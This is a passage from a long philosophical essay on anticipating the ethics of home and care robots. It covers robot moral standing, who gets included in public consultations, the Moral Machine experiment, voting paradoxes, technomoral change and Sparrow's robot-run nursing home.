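Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, defended a kind of speculation that does not aim to predict. He agreed with Nordmann that ethicists must be clear about what anyone can know about the futures they discuss. But he thought speculative ideas had a place if the work was called "explorative philosophy" and not presented as applied ethics. Its purpose is to examine what people assume about human beings and machines when they describe the future. He also thought such descriptions should be examined because they affect decisions whether or not they come true. For example, he noted that a town that expects more children builds schools and hires teachers now.

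Explorative philosophy is not much help to an engineer choosing where to put a camera, but Jesse de Pagter, a researcher at TU Wien, argued that speculation can still be useful in practice to governments. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* (De Pagter, 2021) examines the idea that robots might have a claim to some moral or legal status. European safety law treats factory robots as possible dangers to workers, so they are already "objects of governance", things that officials know how to define and regulate. Social robots are harder to define. De Pagter thinks that lawmakers who discuss whether a robot could have standing have to say what they mean by its autonomy and who should answer for what it does.

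In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that in the long run the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". An open letter from 156 artificial intelligence experts in 14 European countries rejected the idea. The proposal closely resembles Nordmann's example from ten years earlier, except that it concerned compensation instead of crime.

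Some critics object to discussing robots' rights at all. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people own robots, so there is no real question of rights to discuss. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk wanted researchers to turn their attention from robots' rights to human welfare. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist, argued that the case for robot rights revives an old notion of people as property and helps its supporters ignore modern slavery. On this view, a conference on the feelings of care robots takes attention away from people who do badly paid care work or supervise robots in strangers' kitchens through a headset.

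The philosopher David Gunkel, who wants people to explore robot rights, replied that ethics has to test existing moral beliefs, which includes "confronting and thinking the unthinkable". De Pagter added that talk about robots can direct attention to people. When Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to the robot Sophia, commentators asked why a machine apparently had more rights there than some human beings. This suggests that attention to a robot doesn't always draw attention away from people. But the robot was also a publicity stunt, and people could have made the same complaint about Saudi Arabia without it.

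De Pagter makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure whether debates about standing have improved any law. The European case gives the argument limited support, because the proposal made experts explain why they opposed legal personality for robots. But if a robot that is an electronic person breaks someone's wrist, it can pay only if somebody has given it money or insurance. Lawmakers still have to decide whether the manufacturer, the owner or an insurer should provide that, and they could have started with that question. In 2024 the EU extended its rules on defective products to software, and it has not created electronic persons.

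De Pagter accepted that philosophers should probably avoid concerns with no basis in engineering, and that some speculative concepts will turn out to be useless. The question of robots' standing might become urgent if researchers found good evidence that a machine could suffer. Until then, a legislator with little time for home robots would do more good by deciding who pays when someone breaks a wrist in an accident with one.

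## Who does the anticipating, and who is left out?

Ethicists can't study every possible robot, so they have to choose among them, and critics object that academics, engineers, officials and companies make most of the choices. A narrow group can dominate anticipatory ethics in four ways. Experts may decide which futures deserve study. Researchers may write the questions that everyone else answers. The answers may come mainly from people who were easy to recruit. Funders and companies may decide what happens to the results. A project can avoid one of these problems and still have the others. For example, researchers might recruit a representative group of residents but ask them only what colour a robot should be, not whether they want the robot.

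### Experts choose the futures

ETICA's researchers took their futures from texts by officials, academics and companies, so a home carer had no direct way to influence them.

European Union policy on robots drew on similar material. In 2023 de Pagter traced how ethics became central to that policy, using official documents and the foresight reports that expert bodies wrote for EU institutions. Those reports usually relied on experts' statements. Many dealt mainly with industrial robots and jobs, and their writers expected economic growth to offset the harm. Ethics played little part in EU robotics policy before 2015. In 2016, a report for the European Parliament's technology panel treated privacy, liability, safety and health as clearly defined problems that legislation could solve.

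In 2017, the Parliament drew on such studies when it suggested electronic personhood for some robots. Voters elect its members, so experts did not make the policy alone. But the best-known opposition also came from experts, so they supplied much of the argument on both sides. In June 2018, the European Commission appointed another 52 experts to advise on its strategy for AI, which also covered robots. Their 2019 guidelines set out four principles, including fairness and respect for human autonomy, and seven more specific requirements.

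De Pagter welcomed the attention to ethics but thought the resulting plans were mostly top-down and relied too much on general principles. He also reported a harsher criticism, that ethics has turned political questions into specialist ones and so weakened public debate. He proposed that researchers in human-robot interaction, who study how people behave with robots, should help turn the principles into practice. That would bring ethics closer to real machines, but these researchers are also specialists.

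### Researchers write the questions

The worksheet in Axelsson and colleagues' study of wellbeing robots did not limit participants to its six issues, but they could also talk to researchers who were willing to discuss others. Someone filling it in alone might have stopped after the sixth.

Some design projects address narrower questions. In participatory design, the people who will use a product help to design it. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) describes work with older adults that focused on how a robot should look and which tasks it should do. Designers need to know these things, but a participant who would rather spend the money on another hour of human care has no obvious way to say so.

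### The people who are easiest to recruit

Axelsson and colleagues described their three groups as under-represented in robotics, with some reason, since the groups included women in computer science. But they recruited everyone at University of Cambridge events. All 14 of the conference-goers and academics who gave details of their education had degrees. The researchers did not ask the science festival visitors for these details, to protect their privacy. People who are under-represented in robotics may still find it much easier than a night-shift carer to make their views known.

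Research on robots more generally has a similar bias. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the leading conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies where researchers recruit most of their participants. Fewer than a third of the studies gave a location. Of the 272 locations named, 203 were in Western countries, including 112 in the United States. Only 270 studies were clear about education, and in 239 of those the participants were highly educated.

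The review also suggests that researchers often leave out disabled people. Eighteen studies described their participants as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing, although 12 of these aimed to develop technology for disabled people. Men and women took part in similar numbers overall, but assumptions about sex affected some recruitment. One team went to a women's college because "typically women are in charge of cleaning their houses".

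These figures cover all studies with human participants, not just participatory design, and the groups may have been more varied than the incomplete information shows. Seaborn and colleagues described who took part but did not test whether different participants would have changed the results.

Participatory projects can end up with a narrow group even when researchers recruit carefully. *Personal Narratives in Technology Design* describes a project in which 28 Americans aged 70 to 94 spent a year helping to design a social robot. The researchers looked for people with a wide range of incomes, yet 26 of the 28 had a college education and all identified as white.

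Researchers may leave out other people because they do not think of them as users. *In Search of Informal Caregivers in HRI* (2024) argues that research on care robots should consider unpaid carers separately from patients and professional staff. A daughter who looks after her father may have to charge the robot, clean it and free it when it gets stuck, even if nobody consulted her before buying it. Karaosman (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed more recent work and still found that designers did not sufficiently include the people their robots affect.

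### How a consultation can create its public

Lezaun and Soneryd (2007) argue in *Consulting citizens* that the organisers of a consultation partly create the public whose opinion they report. The organisers decide who counts as an ordinary member of the public, how people should behave in a discussion, and what goes into the report.

One of their examples is *GM Nation?*, a British debate about genetically modified (GM) crops. In June 2003, the organisers held six large public meetings, and there were about 40 regional meetings and more than 600 local ones. Anyone could attend, and people sent in 36,557 feedback forms. People at the open meetings were generally critical of GM food.

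The organisers worried that people with strong views would dominate these meetings, so they also set up ten groups of seven or eight people, who met twice, two weeks apart, and kept diaries in between. A recruitment questionnaire excluded anyone who had worked in the biotechnology industry or for a campaigning organisation in the previous five years. Farmers could take part only if they said they had "a completely open mind" about GM crops.

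The debate's steering board reasoned in its report that GM crops matter little in most people's daily lives, so people who came to the open meetings could not be typical. The government then described the small groups as a "control" on the open meetings. It emphasised that the small groups' members felt uncertain and uninformed, and concluded that existing regulations could deal with most of the public's concerns. Yet most of these members had become more worried about GM crops as the discussions went on.

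Seventy or eighty people, chosen partly because they had no commitment on the subject, represented the country. Lezaun and Soneryd found it odd that an attempt to widen political participation would give the most weight to people who had shown no interest in taking part.

The organisers had a real problem, since open meetings attract people with strong views, just as the polls on Robohub attracted people interested in robots. But Lezaun and Soneryd's example shows that screening out committed people introduces another bias. Similar rules for a debate on home robots could exclude the six disabled people on Radka and colleagues' panel, who already lived with assistive robots and did not want a humanoid. Lezaun and Soneryd do not accuse the government of secretly planning the outcome, and they offer no better estimate of British opinion.

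### Who decides what happens to the answers

Robotics4EU, an EU-funded project that consulted citizens, was subtitled "Boosting Wider Adoption of Robotics in Europe". The Danish Board of Technology's *Robotics4EU* says the project will lead to wider acceptance and use of robots, and offers companies a chance to test business ideas and products. The Board, which was responsible for involving citizens, also wanted to know how far they thought robots should shape society, so participants could ask for limits. But it would be awkward for a project meant to increase the use of robots to report that people wanted fewer of them. The Board's description does not say that companies must withdraw products that citizens reject.

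*Publics' views on ethical challenges of artificial intelligence* (Machado, Silva and Neiva, 2023) reviewed 64 studies, some of them about robots. In 29 of the studies, the researchers' motives included building public trust in AI or acceptance of it. Eleven studies aimed to help citizens participate in society or in decisions about AI, and five aimed to address past injustice or exclusion. Only five of the 64 used representative samples of the general public, and researchers rarely asked local communities for their views.

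De Pagter found a similar concern with trust in EU policy. Officials presented ethical robots and AI as a way to win public confidence and distinguish Europe from its competitors. Trust is a reasonable aim if the robots deserve it. But an official who needs the public to trust robots has a reason to prefer answers they can respond to with reassurance over answers that would stop a project.

Participatory design dates back to the 1970s, when Scandinavian workers helped to design the technology they would use in their jobs. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn that companies and public bodies now hold short consultations in which experts may listen politely and then ignore what people need, while the organisation can still say it consulted the public. They call such misuse of public involvement "participation-washing".

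They also count unpaid data work as participation. A person who identifies photographs to pass a website's security check may be helping improve someone's machine-learning system. Similarly, if a robot sends recordings to its manufacturer, the owner's family may help train the next model without having had any say in the design of the current one.

Sloane and colleagues argue from examples and do not count how often companies ignore participants. A company may also listen carefully and reject a suggestion for good reasons, for example because a proposed safety feature would make the robot tip over. Outsiders could more easily distinguish this from ignoring participants if companies published the requests they received, the changes they made in response, and their reasons for refusing the rest.

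### Remedies and their limits

Organisers could choose participants by lottery instead of relying on their own contacts or on whoever visits a science festival. This removes the organisers' influence over whom they invite, but people can still decline. Suppose that 40% of residents have a degree and that graduates are twice as likely as other people to accept an invitation. The share of graduates among those who accept will be:

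(0.4 × 2) ÷ (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.57

The organisers could then hold a second lottery among the volunteers, with quotas that bring graduates back to 40%. Quotas for shyness, exhaustion or distrust of institutions would be harder to set. A lottery is also unlikely to pick members of very small groups, such as people who eat with the help of a robotic arm, so organisers would have to invite them separately. Even if the sample were perfectly representative, participants would still be answering questions written by other people.

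Payment helps people who would otherwise lose a day's wages. SIENNA paid most of its workshop participants the equivalent of about 12 to 24 euros an hour. That might be enough for a student, but a person who looks after a parent also needs someone to take over for the day. Sloane and colleagues want payment for data work too, along with consent and a way to opt out. But payment gives participants no power over the final decision, and they may hesitate to criticise a robot if its manufacturer is paying them.

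Participants could also set the agenda. Before the public meetings of *GM Nation?*, consultants held workshops with groups of 18 to 20 members of the public to find out which questions mattered to them. This reduced the organisers' influence over the questions, but they still controlled who took part, and the government still decided how to use the results.

The Swedish radiation authority also gave participants a role in the report. In 2004 and 2005, it held three meetings about the risks of mobile phones, at which phone companies, officials and campaigners were supposed to work out a shared account of the discussion. Campaigners compared the draft report with tape recordings and concluded that its wording sometimes favoured the authority. The report had not appeared by April 2007. Letting participants check the text made it harder to misreport them, but it also delayed the report. According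 to Lezaun and Soneryd, the authority kept up its dialogue with the campaigners, apparently without changing how it assessed risk.

The results of such meetings depend heavily on the people who run them. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls these people "brokers" and examines how they handle the difference in power between developers and participants. A broker paid by the developer may find it hard to report answers the developer doesn't want to hear.

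Another remedy is to design the robot with the people who will live or work beside it, in the place where they will use it. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* reports that participatory robot design most often relies on workshops, and that participants typically have no contact with a physical robot. *Situated Participatory Design* gives an example of the problems this can miss. Designers used participatory methods to develop a home robot that would reduce falls, but did not bring the real robot into homes until a later evaluation. It was too big for some of the spaces, which a full-size cardboard model in the hallway might have revealed much sooner. People also disliked the ramps it needed to cross their thresholds.

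Such work can continue through several stages of a design. Wacnik, Daly and Verma (2024) reviewed 88 articles on participatory design in all fields, and 65 described involving people at more than one stage. But involving people takes a lot of time, and *How did COVID-19 pandemic affect the older adults' needs for robot technologies* notes that participatory workshops tend to be small as a result. Working in homes also favours people willing to let researchers in. In a care home, the manager might choose which employees take part. By the time there is a working robot to test, its manufacturer may be reluctant to change it.

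Finally, participants need to be free to answer "no robot". Axelsson and colleagues' question "Why a robot?" allows this answer, and a funder could make it practical by letting the project spend its money on a stairlift or a human carer instead. But somebody would still have to decide whose refusal counts. Healthy participants might reject a feeding robot that a disabled man wants so he can eat without a carer. In a care home, one resident might refuse to share the lounge with a robot that the others want. A sponsor committed to wider adoption might also treat every refusal as a fear to overcome.

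### What experts can notice

All of these remedies still require experts, because lay participants may not know what a robot's hardware can do. In one of the studies that Machado and colleagues reviewed, most participants were highly educated but did not understand how detailed sensor data can be. A resident who thinks a robot's cameras only help it avoid the furniture will not object to what the recordings reveal about her sleep or her drinking. An engineer can explain this to her before she gives an opinion.

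Experts can also raise problems before anyone has complained about them. In Robohub's *Robotics needs to get political* (2015), the robotics professor Alan Winfield described a draft guide from a British Standards Institute working group. The group had identified 15 ethical hazards of robots, grouped as societal, legal and financial, environmental, and use-related, and suggested ways to remove or reduce them. It published the draft for comment years before companies began taking orders for household humanoids. Winfield argued that society should debate what robots should do and, even more importantly, what they should not do, rather than leave the final say to experts.

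Nobody asked carers or factory workers to write a list for comparison, so an early list doesn't prove that experts notice more than other people. In the wellbeing-robot study, the academics who worried about employers seeing their data had little or no experience with social robots. They knew enough about workplaces to identify a problem missing from the worksheet.

Participants who rely on experts also need some say in which experts they hear. The organisers of the Swedish meetings struggled to balance researchers who criticised the radiation rules with those who did not. In a consultation about a home robot, participants could choose some of the experts and ask an independent engineer to check the manufacturer's claims about the robot's cameras.

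## Can public opinion settle what a community should want?

Suppose a town avoids every fault critics have found in consultations. It chooses residents by lot, pays them properly, lets them pick some of the experts, and asks them whether the town's care homes should use a humanoid robot. After a month of discussion, 70% say yes. The town now knows that most people there accept the robot. But whether it should use the robot depends on how the robot would affect the people in the homes, including those who voted no and those too ill to take part.

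In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. The town needs a further premise, such as "we should do whatever most informed residents want", to get from the 70% to a recommendation. Few people would accept that premise without exceptions. If 70% wanted the robot to answer white residents' calls first, the town would have to refuse. Yet ignoring the vote altogether would be strange, and philosophers disagree about how much weight it deserves and why.

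### Controversies and moral issues

Brey objected to techno-ethical scenarios on the grounds that a public controversy is not the same as a moral issue, and his objection also applies to the town's discussion. People sometimes quarrel about a technology because they misunderstand it, and he thought an ethicist should set such quarrels aside. They also overlook serious issues when a device is too complex or opaque for them to see what it does. The town's residents might spend a week arguing about a false rumour that the robot sells recordings to advertisers, and never learn that its manufacturer can change who sees the video through a software update.

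Brey expected public debate and careful analysis to overlap a good deal in practice. He also wanted to exclude "parochial moral concerns" that an ordinary ethical analysis would not consider. This advice is harder to follow, because nobody can show that a concern is parochial the way an engineer can show that a rumour is false. If a family objects on religious grounds to a machine washing their father, a philosopher may consider the objection parochial, while the family may consider it the most important thing about the robot.

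### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was the largest attempt to collect moral preferences about machines before those machines were in wide use. It was a website that asked volunteers whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Researchers put it online in English in June 2016 and later translated it into nine other languages. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

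Each session consisted of 13 dilemmas. In one, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The software assembled the dilemmas from 20 characters, including babies, doctors, criminals, homeless people, dogs and cats. It varied nine factors: the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving them required the car to swerve.

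Because the software mixed the factors at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered while averaging over the rest. For age, they took the probability that visitors spared younger characters, subtracted the probability that they spared older ones, and got 0.49. One group had to die each time, so if *p* is the chance that the younger group survived:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, so *p* ≈ 0.75

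Visitors saved the younger group about three times out of four. They also strongly preferred to save human beings over animals and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Visitors from the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young, while Southern visitors had a stronger one. Southern visitors also cared less than others about saving people over pets.

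Some preferences varied with social conditions. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. The researchers did not try to establish why, but the pattern makes it harder to argue that machines should follow local opinion, because a country that treated poor people badly might get cars that were more likely to hit them.

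### Objections to using the results as a guide

In 2017, a German government commission proposed rules for driverless cars, one of which forbids any distinction between people based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues pointed out that this rule clashed with the strong preference for saving the young. They warned that officials who gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a backlash when a car killed a child, but they did not conclude that Germany should change its rule.

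The British philosopher John Harris called the experiment "useless" and was outraged at the idea that mere preferences might decide who should die. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, quote his attack and reject it as too sweeping, but they oppose programming cars to match the results. They argue that policymakers should ignore some preferences, however strong. The experiment did not ask about race, but smaller studies have found that some people discriminate by race, class or disability when choosing whom to save.

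Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could serve as "building blocks" for discussion. Savulescu and colleagues replied that the ranking depends on the region. Respondents in the Eastern cluster, for example, had a stronger preference for sparing people who obeyed the law than for sparing the young. So before anyone can program the strongest preferences into a car, they have to decide whose preferences to count.

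People may also want different things as citizens and as customers, and neither preference is obviously their real opinion. In an earlier study of about 2,000 responses, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But on a scale of 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50, and one that would sacrifice them at 19. Someone might similarly vote for a rule that home robots must stop recording when visitors arrive, and then buy a model that ignores it.

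Lima and Cha (2021) note in *Descriptive AI Ethics* that other critics doubt that dilemmas tell designers much about ordinary situations. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew for certain who would die, whereas a real car would have only probabilities. They also had to choose which of two groups to spare and could not ask for a coin toss that gave everyone an equal chance. Awad and colleagues acknowledged the lack of uncertainty and the self-selected sample, and said policymakers should not treat the data as decisive.

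Even with a better sample, the main problem would remain, because a majority can favour treating some people as less important than others. Suppose two care-home residents fall at the same moment and a robot can reach only one of them quickly. A representative poll might favour helping the younger resident, or a retired judge over a retired cleaner. A home that followed the poll would be treating the cleaner as less important, and a large majority would not excuse that. Officials can still use the Moral Machine results to identify where a rule they consider right will need a careful public explanation.

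### When opinions don't add up

So far it has made sense to speak of what "the community" prefers. But even a community whose members all have clear and reasonable preferences may have no single preference as a group. Imagine a care home choosing between a robot with a camera, a robot that finds its way with other sensors, and no robot. Three groups rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
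|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Robot without a camera | No robot | Robot with a camera |
| Families | Robot with a camera | Robot without a camera | No robot |
| Staff | No robot | Robot with a camera | Robot without a camera |

The residents want help but don't want anyone to watch them. The families want to see that their parents are safe. The staff fear for their jobs, but if they must have a robot, they want video so they aren't blamed for a resident's unexplained bruise.

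If each group has one vote, the robot without a camera beats having no robot, because residents and families prefer it. Having no robot beats the robot with a camera, because residents and staff prefer that. But the robot with a camera beats the one without, because families and staff prefer it. Whatever the home chooses, two of the three groups would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

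A manager who sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. If people first choose between a robot with a camera and one without, the robot with a camera wins, then loses to having no robot. If they first choose between a camera-free robot and no robot, the camera-free robot wins, then loses to the one with a camera. If they first choose between no robot and a robot with a camera, no robot wins, then loses to the camera-free robot. In each case, the manager could truthfully report that a majority supported the result.

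Counting individuals instead of groups may not help. As long as each group has fewer than half the votes, any two can outvote the third and the circle remains. If the families have more than half, they always get their camera, although none of them has to live with it. Awarding points for first, second and third place doesn't help either, because every option gets one first place, one second and one third.

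In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group must prefer one option to another if everyone does, that its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and that no single person may dictate the result.

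Discussion sometimes helps because it brings out the reasons for a ranking. The staff want the camera only as protection against false accusations. If the robot instead kept a secure record of when it touched someone and how hard it gripped, they might prefer the robot without a camera to the one with it. The robot without a camera would then beat both alternatives, since residents and families prefer it to having no robot, and residents and staff would prefer it to the robot with a camera. But discussion may not end this way, and the families could still be right that a camera would prevent a death.

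### Values that change with use

Even a unanimous vote may not last, because living with a robot could change the values by which people judged it. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) distinguishes a technology's "hard" impacts from its "soft" ones. Hard impacts are measurable harms with an identifiable cause, such as injuries from an exploding reactor. Soft impacts are changes in people's relationships, aspirations and norms, including moral ones.

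Swierstra's best-known example is the contraceptive pill. When it reached the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would encourage female licentiousness. Swierstra thinks they were right that it would help change sexual morality, but most of his readers would not call the change corruption. If a Dutch town had voted on the pill at the time, the voters might have rejected it because of consequences that many of their grandchildren would welcome.

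This need not mean that morality is whatever people currently think it is. Swierstra separates values, which indicate what is important, from norms, which are rules for realising those values. Trust is a value, and keeping promises is a norm that serves it. A norm can become outdated while the value behind it survives. Knocking before entering a bedroom protects privacy from human visitors but does nothing about a robot already in the room. People may need a new norm, such as making the robot leave while someone undresses, without caring any less about privacy.

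Sometimes people's understanding of a value changes. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display, led people to worry that anyone they met might be recording them. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined online discussions of the device to see how people were redefining privacy. They wanted a modest form of anticipation that starts from what people say when they encounter a technology rather than from a distant scenario. The method detects moral change early, but it relies on people who like to debate technology online.

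Van de Poel and his co-authors argue that new technologies often disrupt morality by making people uncertain about what is right, a state that can come before they settle on a new view. One of their cases is brain death, a concept doctors adopted after ventilators could keep a body breathing when the brain had stopped working. Someone who answers "don't know" to a question about home robots may be similarly uncertain.

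No simple pattern would let an ethicist predict how robots will change people's morals. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* examines four historical episodes in which technology contributed to radical moral change, and finds several different mechanisms. *Understanding value change* raises a further difficulty by separating what people come to value from whether moral values themselves can change. If everyone in the care home stops minding the camera, what they value has changed, but they may have learned that the camera is harmless, or they may have stopped noticing a real loss.

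One resident may no longer mind the camera because she has learned to switch it off, and another because nobody did anything when she complained. A satisfaction survey would record the same answer for both, but an interviewer might be able to tell them apart by asking why they no longer mind.

### Sparrow's happy nursing home

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow takes this worry about satisfaction further in *Robots in aged care* (2015), which describes a windowless nursing home run entirely by machines. Beds turn the residents, wheelchairs take them to meals, and a device like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. Screens show famous gardens. The residents laugh and chat with their robot companions and seem happy, but no outsider has set foot in the building for five years. Sparrow calls this a dystopia, even assuming the residents are happier than they would be with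 overworked and sometimes rude human staff.

Sparrow's argument depends on what makes a life go well. He prefers an "objective list" theory, on which some things, such as health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. He rejects the view that pleasure alone makes a life go well, because strapping people to their beds and keeping them in ecstasy with drugs would be a bad way to care for them. He also rejects the view that living well is getting what one wants. People lower their ambitions to fit miserable circumstances, which philosophers call adaptive preference, and a person who wants only a large collection of bottle tops does not obviously live well by getting one.

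Sparrow puts two social goods on the list, recognition and respect. Recognition means that others acknowledge someone as a particular individual and a valued member of a community. Respect means that others give the person's goals the same weight as their own. An insult denies someone recognition, and an assault denies them respect. Sparrow thinks robots can provide neither, because they have no inner life and do not share human vulnerability. On this view, a resident who has only robots for company is badly off even if dementia prevents her from realising it.

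This raises the question of who gets to write the list. Sparrow replies that if you ask people what makes a life go well, their answers overlap remarkably. So he relies on opinion too, but on people's general views about a good life rather than their satisfaction with their own lives. The distinction is reasonable because a resident who is content with her robot may still say that nobody should have to live without human company. But his reply does not help much with someone who has thought carefully about the question and disagrees.

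In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), which Sparrow cites, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper name six values that a home-care robot should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, they think autonomy should normally take priority. If a woman would rather risk a week of bruises than use her walking frame, she should be able to turn off the robot's reminders. A person who dislikes all the available company may understandably choose to be alone. People let a 45-year-old make such choices, and Sorell and Draper see no reason to treat a mentally capable 85-year-old differently.

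Sorell and Draper do place limits on following older people's wishes. A robot should not obey its owner's order to drop them from a balcony, because it could not tell whether the owner was in a fit state to decide. Their argument also does not cover people with serious cognitive impairment, who are among those most likely to end up in Sparrow's nursing home. They also don't think designers must follow every preference. In the European project they worked on, panels of older people in Britain, the Netherlands and France cared about mobility, looking after themselves and isolation, but not about "co-learning", in which the robot and its user adapt to each other. Sorell and Draper thought designers might still include co-learning if it did people good, provided the designers had consulted older people and listened to them.

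Sparrow grants that some people may sincerely prefer a robot, especially for bathing, which many find embarrassing with a human carer. He gives three reasons why this doesn't settle the matter. People can freely choose a robot and still lose recognition, which is bad for them. They also choose from the options society leaves them, and if governments fund robots instead of carers' wages, the alternative to a robot may be no help at all. Finally, a robot's designers shape its users' goals and relationships, so users' free choice of the finished robot does not show that anyone gave their interests equal weight when designing it.

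The second reason is the most persuasive, partly because people can accept it without accepting an objective list. It is also compatible with most of what Sorell and Draper say. A council can respect one woman's decision to have a robot bathe her and still act wrongly if it lays off the carers, leaving the next resident with no choice. A trial could show how much the lack of choice matters by offering residents either a human or a robot at the same price and waiting time. If many still chose the robot, it would be harder to dismiss their preference as resignation. Sparrow could still say they were missing something valuable, which the trial couldn't disprove.

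### Opinion as evidence about harm

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, attack the use of robots in aged care but end by proposing a deliberative process involving older people to test whether it is ethical. This makes sense if people's opinions, though sometimes mistaken, are evidence about what is good or bad for them.

Public opinion is better evidence on some subjects than on others. If a care home resident says she feels humiliated when a robot films her in the bathroom, she is almost certainly right. Her objection is also part of what makes the filming wrong, since the same camera might do no harm to someone who had agreed to it. She is much less likely to know whether the company encrypts the video. A carer on the night shift may know better than the resident or the engineer whether the home will cut staff once the robot arrives.

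Lima and Cha propose that philosophers suggest hypotheses, survey researchers test them on the public, and philosophers then revise their arguments. They are mainly interested in who should answer for harm done by autonomous systems. They cite a finding that people wanted to punish such systems even though they knew punishment would not work. Lawmakers can't literally satisfy that wish, but they could investigate what lies behind it, which may be a demand that somebody answer for the injury.

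Used this way, opinion can reveal harms that an analyst has missed and show who would suffer them. It can't show how many humiliations in the bathroom would be justified to prevent one broken hip. A lack of complaints also doesn't show that there is no harm.

### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues adapt the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium to weigh public opinion against moral theory. In Rawls's method, a person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises whichever seem less secure until the two fit together. For example, someone who thinks promises are always binding, but also thinks it is right to break one to save a life, has to give up one of these beliefs. In their collective version, the judgments come from the public and the principles come mainly from established moral theories.

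The first step is to "launder" the opinions. Researchers discard answers that depend on mood or irrelevant wording, make sure participants understand the question and have time to think, and check that the sample reflects the population. They also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues give the example of prenatal testing. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The comparison is imperfect because women who would never end a pregnancy are probably less likely to have the test.

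Where possible, members of the public then discuss the issue, for example in citizens' juries. They pass their conclusions to policymakers and experts, who compare the remaining opinions with the main ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues tried this comparison for the Moral Machine, using three theories. Utilitarians want to produce the most well-being. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids sacrificing one person's rights for the good of others. Contractualists, in Rawls's version, ask which rule people would choose if they did not know whose position they would occupy.

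People in all three traditions would reject the public's preference for saving women over men, so policymakers should ignore it. Utilitarians and contractualists would agree with the public's preference for saving the larger number, so it has a strong claim to guide policy, although a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. Savulescu and colleagues thought an age difference of 70 years might matter but one of ten years might not. Whether a disability should count depends partly on how it affects well-being, and they noted that people usually misjudge what living with a disability would be like for them, and that doctors make the same mistake.

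The procedure could also help with a care robot. Suppose most people think a daughter should be able to watch her father through the robot even though he is mentally capable and refuses. A Kantian would object to overriding him, and a contractualist who didn't know whether they would be the father or the daughter would probably object too. A utilitarian would weigh the falls the video would prevent against the distress it would cause. The majority's view would have little support unless the video prevented far more harm than it caused. All three could accept a robot that called an ambulance when it found him unconscious, and if the public agreed, the town could adopt that rule with some confidence.

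Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set method for cases in which some theories support a popular view and others oppose it. They think public opinion should carry more weight in these cases than in cases where the theories agree. The result also depends on which theories are included. Savulescu and colleagues did not have space to consider every approach, and a Confucian who stressed duties between parents and children might give the daughter a larger say. Counting theories can also lead to the same problem as counting votes. If utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists ranked three robots as the residents, families and staff did, each robot would again lose to another by two to one. So the procedure is better at ruling out popular but indefensible policies than at choosing between defensible ones.

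### Legitimate decisions that may be wrong

The town still has to decide, even when the theories don't settle the question. It can at least decide legitimately, which means that the people who decide have the right to do so and those who must live with the decision have had a fair say. A legitimate decision may still be a mistake, so a resident who voted against the robot can think the others were wrong while accepting that the town was entitled to overrule her, just as people obey traffic laws they would have written differently.

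Savulescu and colleagues argue that the public must have a part in shaping policy in a liberal democracy, but that a majority need not support every law, because elected representatives may pass an unpopular one. They also argue that public support is a reason in favour of a policy, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. The 70% therefore matters even if the residents have no special insight into ethics. They will have to live with the result, and an expert would need more than greater intelligence to justify overruling them.

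A survey gives a decision much less legitimacy than a vote. Respondents don't usually know that anyone will act on their answers, and they can't hold the pollster to account. Visitors to the Moral Machine, which its creators called a "serious game", did not authorise anyone to program cars based on their answers. Lima and Cha add that companies have reasons to ignore public opinion and that business interests greatly influence policymaking. The town's vote would also lose much of its authority if the robot's manufacturer wrote the ballot question.

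Democratic procedures also can't settle every question about how they should be used. Before the town votes, someone has to decide whether families who live elsewhere may take part, and whether care home residents should have a veto over what happens in their own bedrooms. A majority may also lack the right to decide some questions. John Stuart Mill warned of the tyranny of prevailing opinion. A town that could legitimately keep robots out of its public care homes would need much stronger grounds to stop a disabled man from using one in his own kitchen.

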